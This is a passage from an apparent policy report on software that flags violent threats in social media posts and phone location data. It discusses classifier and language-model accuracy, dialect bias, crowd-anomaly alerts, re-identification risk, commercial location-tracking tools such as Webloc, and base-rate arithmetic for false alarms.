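A classifier can also do well in testing and then find nothing when used on new posts. In *Stronger Together*, Wong (2025) trained one on some 25,000 tweets that earlier researchers had gathered by keyword, and it reached 89 percent accuracy. Only 6 percent of those tweets were hate speech, so the model could score well even if it recognised hate speech poorly. Wong then ran it on 10,000 tweets a month each from New Zealand and the United States, from June 2018 to May 2023. It found no hate speech, although the period included the Christchurch mosque attacks, in which a white supremacist killed 51 people. After extra training on 50,000 New Zealand tweets, the model found some.

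Chen and colleagues tested a simple word-counting classifier on actual threats. It classified 74 percent of posts correctly in a set where half were violent. It often missed euphemisms, coded language, and threats inside longer harmless posts, and did especially poorly on historical references such as guillotines.

### Language models and written definitions

Large language models process whole sentences and have already been trained on a wide range of writing. A developer can train one further on labelled threats, or give it a definition of a threat and ask whether a post fits.

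Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, tried further training. They used 915 threatening texts and up to 10,000 harmless ones, and measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. In one of the two hardest tests, Llama-2, a small model by current standards, scored 90, while a word-counting method scored 32. BERT, an older type of language model, scored 25, or 49 when the researchers repeated the threatening examples during training.

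This is a large improvement, but the test left out some of the hardest cases. All the harmless texts came from material already labelled as not hateful, so the test did not measure whether the models could tell a threat from a vicious insult. The test portion contained only about 90 threats.

The lookalike sentences in Sabadin and colleagues' test are harder to classify. The larger version of Qwen3Guard, a model built to screen messages for safety, missed 9 percent of the hateful English sentences and flagged 26 percent of the harmless ones, compared with 61 and 53 percent for the keyword list. PolyGuard, another screening model, missed less than 1 percent of the hateful sentences but flagged 61 percent of the harmless ones. Both models are designed to check requests to chatbots, so this was not their usual task. Most of the researchers work for a company that builds detection systems, though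 they tested only openly available ones.

Indirectly expressed hate remains difficult to detect, even after training. *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (Nge, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, from word counting to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. On a set of extremist tweets with a lot of implicit hate, the OpenAI model did best, with 76 percent accuracy against 66 percent for word counting. On sentences from a white supremacist forum, where the labelled hate was explicit, the OpenAI model reached 93 percent and word counting 90 percent. Labelling every forum sentence harmless would have scored almost as well as word counting, at 89 percent.

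A written definition gives a city more control if the model follows it. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, gave four models separate criteria for offensive wording, harmful intent and practical instructions. The wording criterion told the models to overlook mild, joking or quoted language, but they often flagged it anyway. With the intent criterion, they missed many harmful comments in a set of public comments. GPT-5.2 found only 33 percent of the comments with harmful intent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 25 percent. On a different set, they found 90 and 80 percent respectively.

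The models sometimes conflated the criteria. Llama-3.1 flagged the question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" for containing practical instructions, although it contains none. An investigator would want to distinguish someone who asks how to kill from someone who explains how, because they may need different responses.

Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored each text, and the researchers used fixed rules to turn its scores into labels. In a check of 200 texts, the majority view of five human readers matched the labels for intent 84 percent of the time. Newer models may also do better. Still, the gap between 33 and 90 percent for one model shows that a result on one collection of posts is a poor guide to results on another.

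### When human readers disagree

Every error rate above depends on people's judgement of the right answer, and people disagree. In Zhang and colleagues' check, two readers given the same criterion agreed about harmful intent 71 percent of the time on average.

Three people labelled each post in Chen and colleagues' collection after training together. Their agreement was 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A majority judged 243 posts violent, and the readers disagreed on 676. If all the disagreements were about whether a post was violent, at least 433 posts were labelled non-violent although one reader had judged them violent. The readers split over hypothetical statements, exaggeration, satire and implied threats, similar to the posts about the guitar and the town hall.

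Local knowledge can change how a reader interprets a post. Desmond Patton, a professor of social work, led a group that studied tweets by young people involved with gangs in Chicago. The group sorted posts into aggression, loss and everything else, and employed young people who had once been in gangs to interpret them. Such readers know when a nickname refers to a dead friend or a line comes from a local song. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) cites the group's work as part of its evidence that readers often disagree about what counts as violent.

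*Expressions of loss predict aggressive comments on Twitter among gang-involved youth in Chicago* (Patton et al., 2018) reported that aggressive posts often followed posts about loss within about two days. An outreach worker could visit a grieving teenager in that time and try to ease tensions. A police system that used the same link as a risk score would put grieving people under suspicion, most of whom pose no threat.

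### African American English

Software makes more mistakes about some people's ordinary speech than about others'. The best-documented case is African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. Sabadin and colleagues describe two 2019 studies that showed this. Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Human labellers were partly responsible, and called fewer tweets offensive when they knew the likely dialect. Davidson and colleagues trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found the same kind of bias in all of them.

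More recent tests still find bias against African American English. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a widely used toxicity classifier scored it as 1.8 times as toxic on average as Standard American English. For "identity hate", the scores were 8.8 times as high.

Language models can pass the bias on when they replace human labellers. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had language models label seven collections of posts and trained classifiers on the results. The classifiers wrongly flagged tweets in African American English more often than tweets in Standard American English. Mentioning the dialect in the instructions made the models assign even more of these tweets to categories such as hate or abuse, although the same information had made Sap's human labellers more lenient. Developers who mention dialect in the prompt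 to reduce the bias could therefore make it worse.

*Who Speaks Matters* (2025) reports that signs of dialect in a text changed language models' verdicts on hate speech more often than explicit statements of the speaker's identity did, and that larger models were more robust. These studies measure toxicity and hate speech, so a city would still need to test for the same bias in threat detection, using posts by its own residents. If the system is biased, some groups will face more false alarms per post before any officer has made a decision.

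### Other languages and mixed text

Language models have narrowed the gap between English and many other languages, but some languages have gained very little. The table shows results for three of the systems that Sabadin and colleagues tested. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of harmless sentences flagged because they resemble hateful ones, and the second is the percentage of hateful sentences missed.

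| Language | Keyword list | Qwen3Guard, larger version | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53 / 61 | 26 / 9 | 61 / 1 |
| German | 31 / 83 | 31 / 16 | 65 / 6 |
| Arabic | 4 / 100 | 29 / 63 | 69 / 16 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0 / 100 | 20 / 77 | 57 / 40 |

The keyword list contained Hindi words in their native script, so it matched no Hindi typed in Latin letters. A buyer who looked only at false alarms could conclude that the list treated Hindi speakers best, even though it missed any threats they typed in Latin letters. An auditor therefore needs the rates of both false alarms and missed threats for every language.

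The researchers also measured how often each system would score a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one, where 50 percent is chance. Across nine of the eleven languages, the smaller Qwen3Guard averaged 65 percent and the larger one 81 percent. In Arabic the score rose only from 55 to 59 percent, and in Hindi written in Latin letters it stayed at 54. PolyGuard did no better in either language, although its training covered both. Individual native speakers, judged on their yes-or-no answers, scored 86 percent in Arabic and 92 percent in Hindi.

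People who speak several languages often mix them in one sentence or write one in another's alphabet, but test collections seldom include such text. Where data was scarce, RED-Alert trained its software in English and used a small bilingual dictionary to apply what it had learned to the other language. This method works best for words with a close English equivalent. It is likely to be weakest for slang, local insults and jokes, which often determine whether a post is a threat.

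### From threatening words to violent acts

Even software that interpreted every post perfectly could not identify who intended to act, or who was able to, because it would have only what people had written.

Many attackers reveal their plans beforehand, which researchers call leakage. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Gill, Horgan and Deckert studied 119 lone-actor terrorists. Of these, 64 percent had told family or friends that they intended to take part in terrorism, and 59 percent had written letters or made public statements about their beliefs without mentioning violence. However, much leakage happens in conversations that social media monitoring cannot reach, and many of the public statements would look like support for a cause.

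Attackers also seldom warn their targets. Fein and Vossekuil (1999) examined 83 people who had attacked, or come close to attacking, prominent public figures in the United States. Fewer than a tenth had sent a direct threat to the target or the police. A system that searches for explicit threats against public figures would have missed nearly all of these people unless they had posted their plans publicly.

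The finding that 64 percent of attackers talked about their plans does not tell us what share of people who talk this way will attack. Estimating that share requires following people who have made threats. *Threats to kill* (Warren and colleagues, 2008) followed 613 people convicted in the Australian state of Victoria of threatening to kill someone. Within ten years, 44 percent had a further conviction for violence, and 3 percent had one for homicide, so police have good reason to take such people seriously. But these threats had led to convictions, and the share who go on to violence is probably much smaller among everyone who writes something threatening online.

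Violent posts far outnumber attacks. On Parler, which was used in planning the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Chen and colleagues judged 158 of 10,093 posts violent, or about 1.6 percent. At that rate, a platform with a million posts a day would carry more than 15,000 violent ones, while Europol counted 142 attacks and plots in a whole year. Almost none of the people who write such posts will ever attack anyone, and those who will may use the same words as the rest.

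Studies of extremist language do little to distinguish people who support attacks from people who carry them out. De Smedt and colleagues collected their jihadist tweets mainly after ten attacks and did not examine whether earlier tweets had contributed to the attacks. Their classifier learned how supporters celebrate an attack, which may differ from how an attacker writes the week before one.

Investigators judge whether someone will act by looking for behaviour such as buying a weapon, visiting the target, settling debts or saying goodbye to relatives. Posts sometimes mention these things, but a person hiding a plan will leave them out.

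## Adding location data from phones

An attacker who posts nothing online may still carry a phone while he buys a weapon or visits his target, so location data could reveal some of what posts leave out. It can also help a city estimate how many people are in a place at a given moment. Its usefulness for either purpose depends on the source of the data.

### Where the positions come from

Some people share their position knowingly. Gerber's 1.5 million Chicago tweets came from users who had attached coordinates, but most people don't, and in 2019 Twitter stopped letting users add an exact position to an ordinary tweet. Safety apps also rely on users to send their position. *Smart City Integrated Platform* (2024) describes a South Korean app with a "Safe Return Home Service". When someone requests it, nearby street cameras follow the person home, and the system alerts police in an emergency.

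Users can also reveal a place by accident, because software can pick out a street name in a post's text or a landmark in a photo. However, the user may be somewhere else.

Phone operators collect users' positions automatically. Each time someone calls, texts or goes online, the network records the time and the mast that handled the connection. Some operators turn these records into detailed population maps. *Population Concentration in High-Complexity Regions within City during the heat wave* (2024) uses counts from the Korean operator SK Telecom for squares 50 metres wide. But a fine grid does not prove that the positions are accurate. *Context-Aware Displacement Estimation from Mobile Phone Data* (2026), which presents a method for tracking displaced people, acknowledges that its network-based positions still need checking against GPS.

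Ordinary apps supply the data that brokers sell. *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), an investigation by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes the two main routes. First, many apps contain tracking code from other companies, which can collect whatever the app can access. Second, when an app is about to show an ad, an automated auction sends the user's data to dozens or hundreds of companies so that they can bid. Surveillance vendors can join the auction or buy the data from a participant. The data from both routes usually includes an advertising ID, a code that stays with the phone and lets companies link its positions over time.

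Users may have agreed to share their location with a weather app, but few would expect the police to receive it. Collins (2026), in *Are your Android apps secretly sharing your location with advertisers?*, reports that some developers accidentally leave location sharing switched on when they add another company's code to their apps.

| Source | Does the user share it knowingly? | Precision | Who is missing |
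|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates on posts | Yes | A few metres | Most people who post |
| Places inferred from posts | Often not | From a building to a whole city | Anyone who mentions or shows no place |
| Safety apps | Yes | A few metres outdoors | Everyone who has not asked for help |
| Phone-network records | No | Often hundreds of metres in cities, kilometres elsewhere | People without phones and, usually, other operators' customers |
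| Ordinary apps | They may consent without knowing who buys the data | A few metres with GPS, a whole city if inferred from an internet address | People who refuse location access or avoid such apps |

Nearly all of these sources omit young children, some older people and anyone whose phone is off. Researchers are still developing corrections for these gaps, as in *Behavioral calibration of mobile-phone GPS data for population-representative analyses* (2026). Such corrections can improve estimates of how many people are in a square, but they cannot recover the movements of an attacker who left his phone at home.

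### How software spots an unusual crowd

Crowd-anomaly detection software divides the city into cells. For each cell and hour of the week, it uses past data to estimate the normal number of phones and how much that number varies. It then flags any count far above normal. Suppose a cell beside a station usually contains 400 phones at six on a Tuesday evening, with a standard deviation of 50. With a cutoff of three standard deviations, the software issues an alert when the count exceeds 550.

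A city with 10,000 cells that checks each one every hour makes 240,000 checks a day. If the counts followed a normal distribution, each check would have a 0.135 percent chance of exceeding the cutoff even when nothing unusual was happening:

240,000 × 0.00135 = 324 alerts a day

The 324 chance alerts a day amount to one every four and a half minutes. If the system also flagged unusually low counts, there would be 648 a day. Raising the cutoff to four standard deviations would reduce the 324 to about eight, and raising it to five would reduce them to one every two weeks. But at five, the station cell would need more than 650 phones to trigger an alert, so the system would miss a crowd of 240 extra people.

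Real counts do not follow a normal distribution exactly. In a cell that averages one phone an hour, five phones are enough to exceed the three-deviation cutoff. If phones arrive independently, this happens in about 0.37 percent of hours, almost three times as often as the normal distribution predicts. People also arrive in groups, such as when a train pulls in or a cinema empties, which makes high counts even more common.

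Concerts and football matches add many more alerts. If a match pushes 15 cells over the cutoff for four hours, it produces 60 alerts, unless the software merges neighbouring ones. When the band BTS performed in central Seoul in March 2026, one operator recorded about twice as many connected devices in the area as a week earlier, according to Asia Economy's *AI-Powered Telecom and Ultra-Precise Mapping Technologies Shine at BTS Concert*. Carnivals also change the daily pattern. *Trends in urban flows* (2025) compares two Mondays near High Street Kensington station in London. The ordinary Monday has peaks at rush hour and lunchtime, but on the Monday of the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival the sensors counted more than 4,000 people an hour from 9 am to 7 pm. Weather can affect the whole city at once, for example when a hot evening fills the parks.

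Developers can reduce these alerts by giving the software a calendar of events or by comparing each cell with its neighbours, but this can hide the crowds that a safety team needs to see. *Uncovering Issues in the Radio Access Network by Looking at the Neighbors* (2025) tested a neighbour-based detector during a football match at a stadium with more than 80,000 seats. The detector raised no alarm in any of the 204 surrounding cells. Its developers wanted this result because they were looking for faulty equipment, but a crowd-safety system that did the same would have missed the crowd.

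Combining locations with posts does not necessarily prevent false alarms. The drummer's festival would trigger a keyword alert for his post and a crowd alert for the square. An operator might think the crowd alert confirms the keyword alert, although the same harmless festival caused both.

### The test on Rwandan phone records

*Spatiotemporal Detection of Unusual Human Population Behavior Using Mobile Phone Data* (Dobra, Williams and Eagle, 2014) reports one of the more realistic tests. Earlier studies started from a known disaster and looked for its effect on phone use. Dobra and colleagues first used software to find unusual days, then searched for events that could explain them.

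The study used phone records from one operator in Rwanda between June 2005 and January 2009. It divided the country into squares five kilometres wide, of which 155 contained a phone mast. For each square with a mast, the software compared the number of calls people made in a day, and how often they moved between squares, with other days in the same 60-day period. It then grouped neighbouring squares that were unusual on the same day. The table shows some of the largest or most relevant results.

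| Date | What changed | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2005 | More calls and movement at 4 sites | Armed attacks nearby the day before |
| 15 January 2006 | Fewer calls at 16 sites | Armed men ransacked a newspaper editor's home that day |
| 26 November 2006 | Less movement at 13 sites | A protest by 15,000 people in Kigali the day before |
| 19 September 2007 | Fewer calls and less movement at 53 sites | Floods in the north-west |
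| 3 February 2008 | More calls and movement at 10 sites | Earthquakes that day |
| 24 April 2008 | Fewer calls and less movement at 61 sites | None found |
| 19 November 2008 | Fewer calls and less movement at 45 sites | Large protests that day |
| 24 December 2008 | More calls and movement at 59 sites | Christmas Eve |

The earthquake is the most convincing match. Nine of the ten sites were within 50 kilometres of the epicentres, and they included every Rwandan site within that distance. Other matches are much weaker. Only half of the 16 sites with fewer calls in January 2006 were in the Kigali area, where the editor lived, and it is hard to see why an attack on one house would reduce calls across such a wide area. The September 2007 drop covered the whole country, although the reported floods were in one region.

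Dobra and colleagues counted both rises and falls in phone use as anomalies, and they allowed an event to precede the anomaly by a day. With rules this flexible and several years of news to search, some matches could easily be coincidences. The researchers also found emergencies that left no detectable change in phone use. The unexplained drop in April 2008 lasted two days and covered most of the country. They did not calculate an overall hit rate or false-alarm rate, so a city cannot use the study to estimate how many alerts to expect or how many emergencies the method would miss.

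Phone use tended to fall after protests and violence and to rise on holidays. Dobra and colleagues suggest that people stay at home when they feel threatened. A system that flagged only surges would have flagged Christmas but missed most of the protests matched to changes in phone use. None of the changes matched to protests or violence gave any warning, because they came on the same day as the event or the day after. A police commander would also need much finer data than daily counts in five-kilometre squares.

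### Crowd warnings in Shanghai and Seoul

Advance warning is more realistic when the danger comes from the crowd itself. On 31 December 2014, 36 people died in a crush on the Bund, Shanghai's riverside promenade. In *Early Warning of Human Crowds Based on Query Data from Baidu Map* (2016), Zhou, Pei and Wu, who worked for the Chinese company Baidu, studied whether data from its map app could have been used to warn of the crush. People often look up a route before they leave, so searches for a destination should rise before the crowd arrives. On about 80 percent of days in 2014, searches for the Bund peaked at least an hour before the number of phones there did.

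Their method issues a warning when searches for a place in one hour exceed a limit based on a year of daily peaks. They tested it at six places in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. In the examples they present, it would have given one to three hours' notice of the crowd on the Bund and of crowds at a match between Real Madrid and AC Milan, the final of a television singing contest and several other events.

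Zhou and colleagues counted a warning as correct if the number of phones later passed a high threshold, whether or not anyone was in danger. The warning for the football match therefore counted as a success. A station manager deciding whether to close an entrance might agree, but police looking for a dangerous crowd would have to treat it as a false alarm. The study's precision figure therefore measures how well the method forecasts crowds, and gives little indication of how many warnings would precede an injury. Zhou and colleagues describe a dense crowd as necessary but not sufficient for a crush.

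South Korea built a national system after the Itaewon crush in Seoul in October 2022, which killed 159 people. Apolitical's *Establishment and operation of a data based k infection management support system* reports that the system began operating at 100 locations in December 2023, using phone-mast records and information about each place to estimate the risk. A crowd that is harmless when spread across a 50-metre cell can be deadly if most of it is in one alley. According to *Unraveling the causes of the Seoul Halloween crowd-crush disaster*, the worst crowding in Itaewon was in an alley less than four metres wide on average.

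There were other failures besides missing data, and a crowd alert would have helped only if someone had been ready to act on it. Financial News (2025) reports that a government audit found the police had no crowd-control plan for Halloween that year and neglected emergency calls. They had concentrated their officers on rallies near the president's office.

### Does location data help detect violence?

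These results support using location data to detect crowding, ideally with enough notice to manage it. The evidence for violence is much weaker. In Rwanda, phone use changed after some violent events but not others. In *Detection of anomalous spatio-temporal patterns of app traffic*, Medina, Babul and colleagues (2024) used much finer data, recorded every 15 minutes, and found unusual patterns of app traffic after a bombing in Lyon in May 2019. This doesn't show that app traffic can warn of an attack, but such data could help an ambulance service see how far a disturbance has spread.

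A crowd count is unlikely to reveal a bomber before an attack because one more phone makes no visible difference. Detecting one would require software that tracks individuals and identifies unusual journeys. The US National Security Agency tried something similar with phone records from Pakistan in a programme called SKYNET.

Recent research on individual journeys relies heavily on simulations because public location data rarely comes with a reliable record of which activities were unusual (*Urban Anomalies*, 2024). *CoBAD* (2025) tested a detector on the simulated movements of 20,000 people in Tokyo over two months. The researchers altered some journeys, for instance by making unrelated people appear in the same place at the same time, so that 2,595 of 3.47 million events were anomalous. The detector outperformed all the earlier methods in the comparison. But it was looking for anomalies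 that the researchers had inserted, and real meetings between strangers are usually harmless, such as parties or job interviews.

None of these studies tests whether adding phone locations to posts improves the detection of violence, so a city should ask sellers for a test with and without the location data, like the one Gerber ran for tweets.

### Identifying people from their movements

Sellers often describe location data as anonymous because it contains no names. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) tested how well the absence of names protects people's identities, using 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people. They picked a few points at random from a person's record, each a place and an hour, and checked whether anyone else's record contained the same points. Four points were enough to single out 95 percent of people.

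Other people can easily learn where you were at a few particular times. A colleague might know that you were at the office at nine on Monday, at a dentist's on Tuesday afternoon, at a concert on Friday night and at the airport on Sunday. If only one phone's location record contains all four points, a colleague with access to the data can find it and see where else you went. Public posts can also reveal these points, so posting about meals and concerts may help strangers identify your phone.

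The share of people who can be singled out depends on the data. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four location points singled out nearly 75 percent of people in Shenzhen, China. People who seldom use their phones leave fewer points and are harder to identify. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* found that a larger population offers limited protection.

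Other kinds of travel data carry the same risk. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* describes how people used photographs of celebrities getting into New York taxis to find the celebrities' journeys in published taxi records. The photographs showed the cabs' identification numbers, which the city had disguised badly in the records.

Totals for a cell are much safer than individual records. Zhou and colleagues used only hourly totals of searches and phones, and argue that nobody could identify a user from them. A city that wants to prevent crushes can ask an operator for these totals without receiving any individual's movements. However, the operator still holds the detailed records, and a very small total may describe a single household.

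### Webloc and Tangles

Police can also buy records of individuals' movements. The American company Penlink sells Tangles, which searches social media, and offers an add-on, Webloc, that provides phone locations alongside people's posts. Cyphers (2022) reported in *Inside Fog Data Science* that Fog Data Science, an earlier seller, supplied US police with locations from thousands of apps.

Tangles users can search for a name, phone number or keyword across many platforms and map a person's contacts. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE acquires cellphone location data and social media monitoring tools* (2026), the software also tries to identify faces, analyses the sentiment of posts and lets users put accounts on a watch list.

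In Webloc, an analyst can draw a boundary on a map, choose a period and get a list of phones that were inside. The analyst can then follow a phone to other places, or search for phones that appeared at two locations. Citizen Lab obtained a 2021 sales document that claims coverage of 500 million devices and advises analysts to infer the owner's home and workplace from where the phone usually is at night and during the day. Once an analyst has used the address to find a name, Tangles can find the person's accounts. Police could use the two tools together to list the names and opinions of people who were near a protest.

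Webloc can also alert users when a phone enters a monitored area, but its data may arrive too late to stop an attack. According to the older documents that Citizen Lab obtained, the data is updated every four to 24 hours. Schneier (2026), in *Another Way Police Are Locating People from Their Smartphones*, quotes a Bloomberg investigation that found hourly updates and 12 months of history. Even with hourly updates, an attacker could be in the area for most of an hour before the alert.

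US Immigration and Customs Enforcement bought licences for both products worth up to $2.3 million for the year from September 2025. Citizen Lab also identified as customers Hungarian domestic intelligence, the police of El Salvador and US police departments, including those of Los Angeles and Elk Grove, California. *Security Agencies Worldwide Found to Use Ad-Based Surveillance System* (Mackay, 2026) reports that Bloomberg later found customers in the UK, Germany, the Netherlands, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and several other countries. US agencies have used such data without a warrant, which raises questions related to those in Chatrie v. United States, a case about police demands for data on phones near a crime scene.

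The best-documented local use is in Tucson, Arizona. Police there bought the tools for sex-trafficking investigations, according to an internal report that Citizen Lab describes. They also used them to investigate thefts of cigarettes worth thousands of dollars. Officers looked for phones that had been near several of the thefts and found an apartment where those phones kept ending up afterwards. They identified the suspect's workplace and his former girlfriend. The department also monitored protests during visits by presidential and vice-presidential candidates.

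The Tucson theft case shows that purchased location data can help solve a crime, particularly when the same phone appears at several scenes, but it doesn't show that the data can give early warning. Other customers seem to have got less from the tools. Pinal County, Arizona, paid about $90,000, but a spokesman for its sheriff said one analyst had used the software only a few times. The sheriff of Goliad County, Texas, described a search that found six phones at both an immigration checkpoint and a shop, but did not say whether it led to an arrest.

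In a statement to the Committee to Protect Journalists, Penlink (2026) said Citizen Lab's report contains "significant inaccuracies and mischaracterizations" of its current products and customers. It told Citizen Lab that Webloc holds only locations linked to device identifiers, without users' age, gender or interests, and that Penlink's suppliers obtain consent and remove sensitive locations. It also said customers use its tools to find kidnapped children and identify potential terrorist threats. Citizen Lab could not verify the claim about age, gender and interests, and a Penlink document apparently created in 2025 says Webloc "generates demographic insights".

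Citizen Lab could not assess the accuracy of Webloc's current data, but notes that much of the location data in the advertising trade is wrong. Such errors are a serious problem when police start with a place and treat every phone listed there as a lead, because an error of 100 metres could place someone who was asleep at home at a riot. They matter far less when an investigator already knows which phone to follow and needs only some correct positions for it.

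## Estimating false alarms and testing accuracy claims

A buyer can use a seller's error rates and an estimate of the base rate to work out what share of the alerts will be correct.

### From error rates to correct alerts

Suppose a city monitors 1,000,000 accounts, 10 of which belong to people who will carry out an attack. The software has a recall of 90 percent, so it flags nine of the ten. Its false-positive rate is 1 percent, so it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless accounts. About one in 1,100 flagged accounts belongs to a future attacker.

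The same sum works for any system:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The table shows how precision changes as the false-positive rate falls, with the base rate fixed at 10 in a million and recall at 90 percent.

| False-positive rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
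| 0.01% | 9 | about 100 | 8% |
| 0.0009% | 9 | about 9 | 50% |

For half the alerts to be correct, the software can flag no more than about nine harmless accounts per million. A buyer learns very little here from a claim of "99 percent accuracy", because software that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.999 percent of the accounts.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, expresses the requirement as a single number, the likelihood ratio. This is recall divided by the false-positive rate, or how many times more likely the software is to flag a real case than a harmless one. For half the alerts to be correct, the ratio must equal the number of harmless cases per real one, which is 99 if 1 percent of cases are real and 99,999 in the city above.

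Existing tools for predicting violence fall far short of that. Pollanen calculates a ratio of 4.3 for predictions of violent reoffending by COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants. In the Florida data he used, 17.3 percent of defendants reoffended violently, and 47 percent of the program's high-risk labels were correct. With the same ratio and a base rate of 2 percent, only 8 percent of those labels would be correct. The base rate also helps explain why EMBERS, which forecast protests in countries with hundreds of them a month, was far more precise than a search for attackers is likely to be.

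Some sellers instead quote the AUC, the chance that the software scores a random real case above a random harmless one. The AUC stays the same however rare the real cases are. Pollanen estimates that an AUC of 0.70 goes with a precision of about 70 percent when half the cases are real, but only about 10 percent when 3 percent are. Adjusting the scores to match observed frequencies can make the stated probabilities more accurate, but it keeps the cases in the same order, so the software separates attackers from other people no better than before.

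### Posts, accounts and working hours

If each of the million accounts posts five times a day, the system has 5 million posts to examine. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, it issues 5,000 false alerts a day. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, a day's false alerts take staff 833 hours, or about 104 eight-hour shifts. To cover that work seven days a week, the city would need about 146 full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and illness.

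A city can also estimate the review workload from a system's measured precision. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, calculates the share of all posts that people must review as recall × base rate ÷ precision. The study estimated that 0.16 percent of posts were hateful. If a system found 80 percent of them with a precision of 5 percent, reviewers would have to check 2.56 percent of all posts. At 5 million posts a day, that is 128,000 posts to review daily.

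A low false-positive rate per post can also mean a high rate per person. Someone who posts five times a day writes 1,825 posts a year. If errors fell at random, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent per post would give that person an 84 percent chance of at least one false alert that year. Errors probably cluster on people whose ordinary language resembles a threat, such as the drummer, so fewer people would be flagged, but some of them repeatedly. A contract should therefore specify the unit and period for any error rate.

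### The case against searching for terrorists

The best-known version of the base-rate argument is in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2006). He imagined a system that examines a trillion events a year, such as emails, phone calls and purchases, which is about ten a day for every American. Ten of the trillion events belong to terrorist plots. The system misses one terrorist event in a thousand and wrongly flags one harmless event in a hundred.

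The system would then produce 10 billion false alarms a year, or a billion for each plot and 27 million a day. Even with one false alarm per million events, police would face about 2,750 a day. The arithmetic is correct apart from slight rounding.

The assumptions are easier to challenge. Schneier assumes that each plot produces a single event, but a real plot would probably leave several traces that software could combine. He also assumes that police investigate every alarm. His recall of 99.9 percent is unrealistically high, as he says, but his false-positive rate of 1 percent is not especially good. A developer could accept more misses in exchange for far fewer false alarms.

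False alarms remain a problem when counted by person instead of by event. At one false alarm per million events, an American who produces 3,650 events a year has about a 0.36 percent chance of being falsely flagged at least once that year. Across the US population, that is about a million people a year.

Schneier's *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2006) reprints a calculation by Floyd Rudmin, a professor at a Norwegian university, of how many people a system would correctly and wrongly identify as terrorists. Rudmin assumed 1,000 terrorists among 300 million Americans, a recall of 40 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent. The system would then make 400 correct identifications and 30,000 false ones, so 1.3 percent would be correct. Raising recall to 70 percent increases this share to 2.3 percent. With a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.001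 percent, it reaches 23 percent. Rudmin called the system useless in all three cases because its identifications would be right less often than a coin flip.

The abstract of *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist* (Munk, 2017) describes the number in the title as potential, and it holds only under fairly extreme conditions. A system with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 percent would reach it if there were one terrorist per ten million people. In the city with ten attackers per million, the same false-positive rate gives about 1,100 false alerts for each correct one. A similar figure of 10,000 to one circulated in 2013. Corey Chivers, the doctoral student who produced it, had assumed one terrorist per million people. He told Bialik (2013), in *Ethics Aside, Is NSA's Spy Tool Efficient?*, that it was a thought experiment and not a hard estimate.

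Munk also argues that, whatever the ratio, the predictions may be statistically poor, and a system can reinforce its own errors by learning from its earlier predictions. Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci (2020), in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism*, likewise conclude that machine learning on bulk data is unlikely to pinpoint terrorists, whose characteristics are diverse. Chatham House's *Artificial Intelligence Prediction and Counterterrorism* (2019), however, calls accurate prediction for counterterrorism "speculative but feasible".

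### Ranking cases for cheap review

Readers of Schneier's blog quickly found the weak point in Rudmin's conclusion. If someone flipped a coin for every American, the half who got heads would contain only one terrorist per 300,000 people. Rudmin's first system produces a group with one terrorist per 76 people, nearly 4,000 times the proportion. Whether that is useful depends on what it costs to check the group.

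One reader sketched how the checking might work. About 30 analysts would reduce the 30,000 people to 3,000, of whom perhaps 100 were terrorists. A more thorough review would leave 300 or 400 people, including 50 terrorists, for police to investigate. The reader admitted to making up the numbers, but they illustrate the tradeoff in staged review. Police would find one terrorist for every six to eight people they investigated, but the software would have missed 600 of the original 1,000 terrorists and the analysts another 350.

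There is evidence that software can rank posts better than it can classify them. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets, sampled to represent one full day on Twitter. On average across eight languages, 0.29 percent were hateful, and 0.025 percent were violent hate speech. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall, and GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision. But about half the hateful tweets were among the 3.2 percent of tweets with the highest scores.

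For the city's 5 million daily posts, the same result would mean reading 160,000 posts to find about 7,250 hateful ones, or roughly one in 22, compared with one in 345 in an untargeted search. Finding the rest would take much more reading. According to *HateDay* (2024), an earlier study from the same group, catching more than 80 percent of hateful tweets would require people to review at least 10 percent of all tweets. Reviewing 1 percent would catch 20 to 40 percent of the hateful tweets in most of the languages and countries studied.

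A social media company can afford this work more easily than a city can, and its reviewers have a simpler question to answer. They can usually tell whether a tweet is hateful by reading it, whereas police want to know whether the author will attack someone, and ten minutes with the post may not be enough to decide. Ranking is a good reply to the base-rate argument only if the review that follows is affordable and can rule people out.

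Examining fewer people can also make review manageable. Suppose relatives, teachers or other users have reported 2,000 of the million accounts, and five of the ten attackers are among them. With the same recall of 90 percent and false-positive rate of 1 percent, the software would flag four or five attackers and about 20 harmless accounts. Its precision would be 18 percent, about 200 times the precision of scanning everyone, but it would never examine the other five attackers.

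### Adding a second filter

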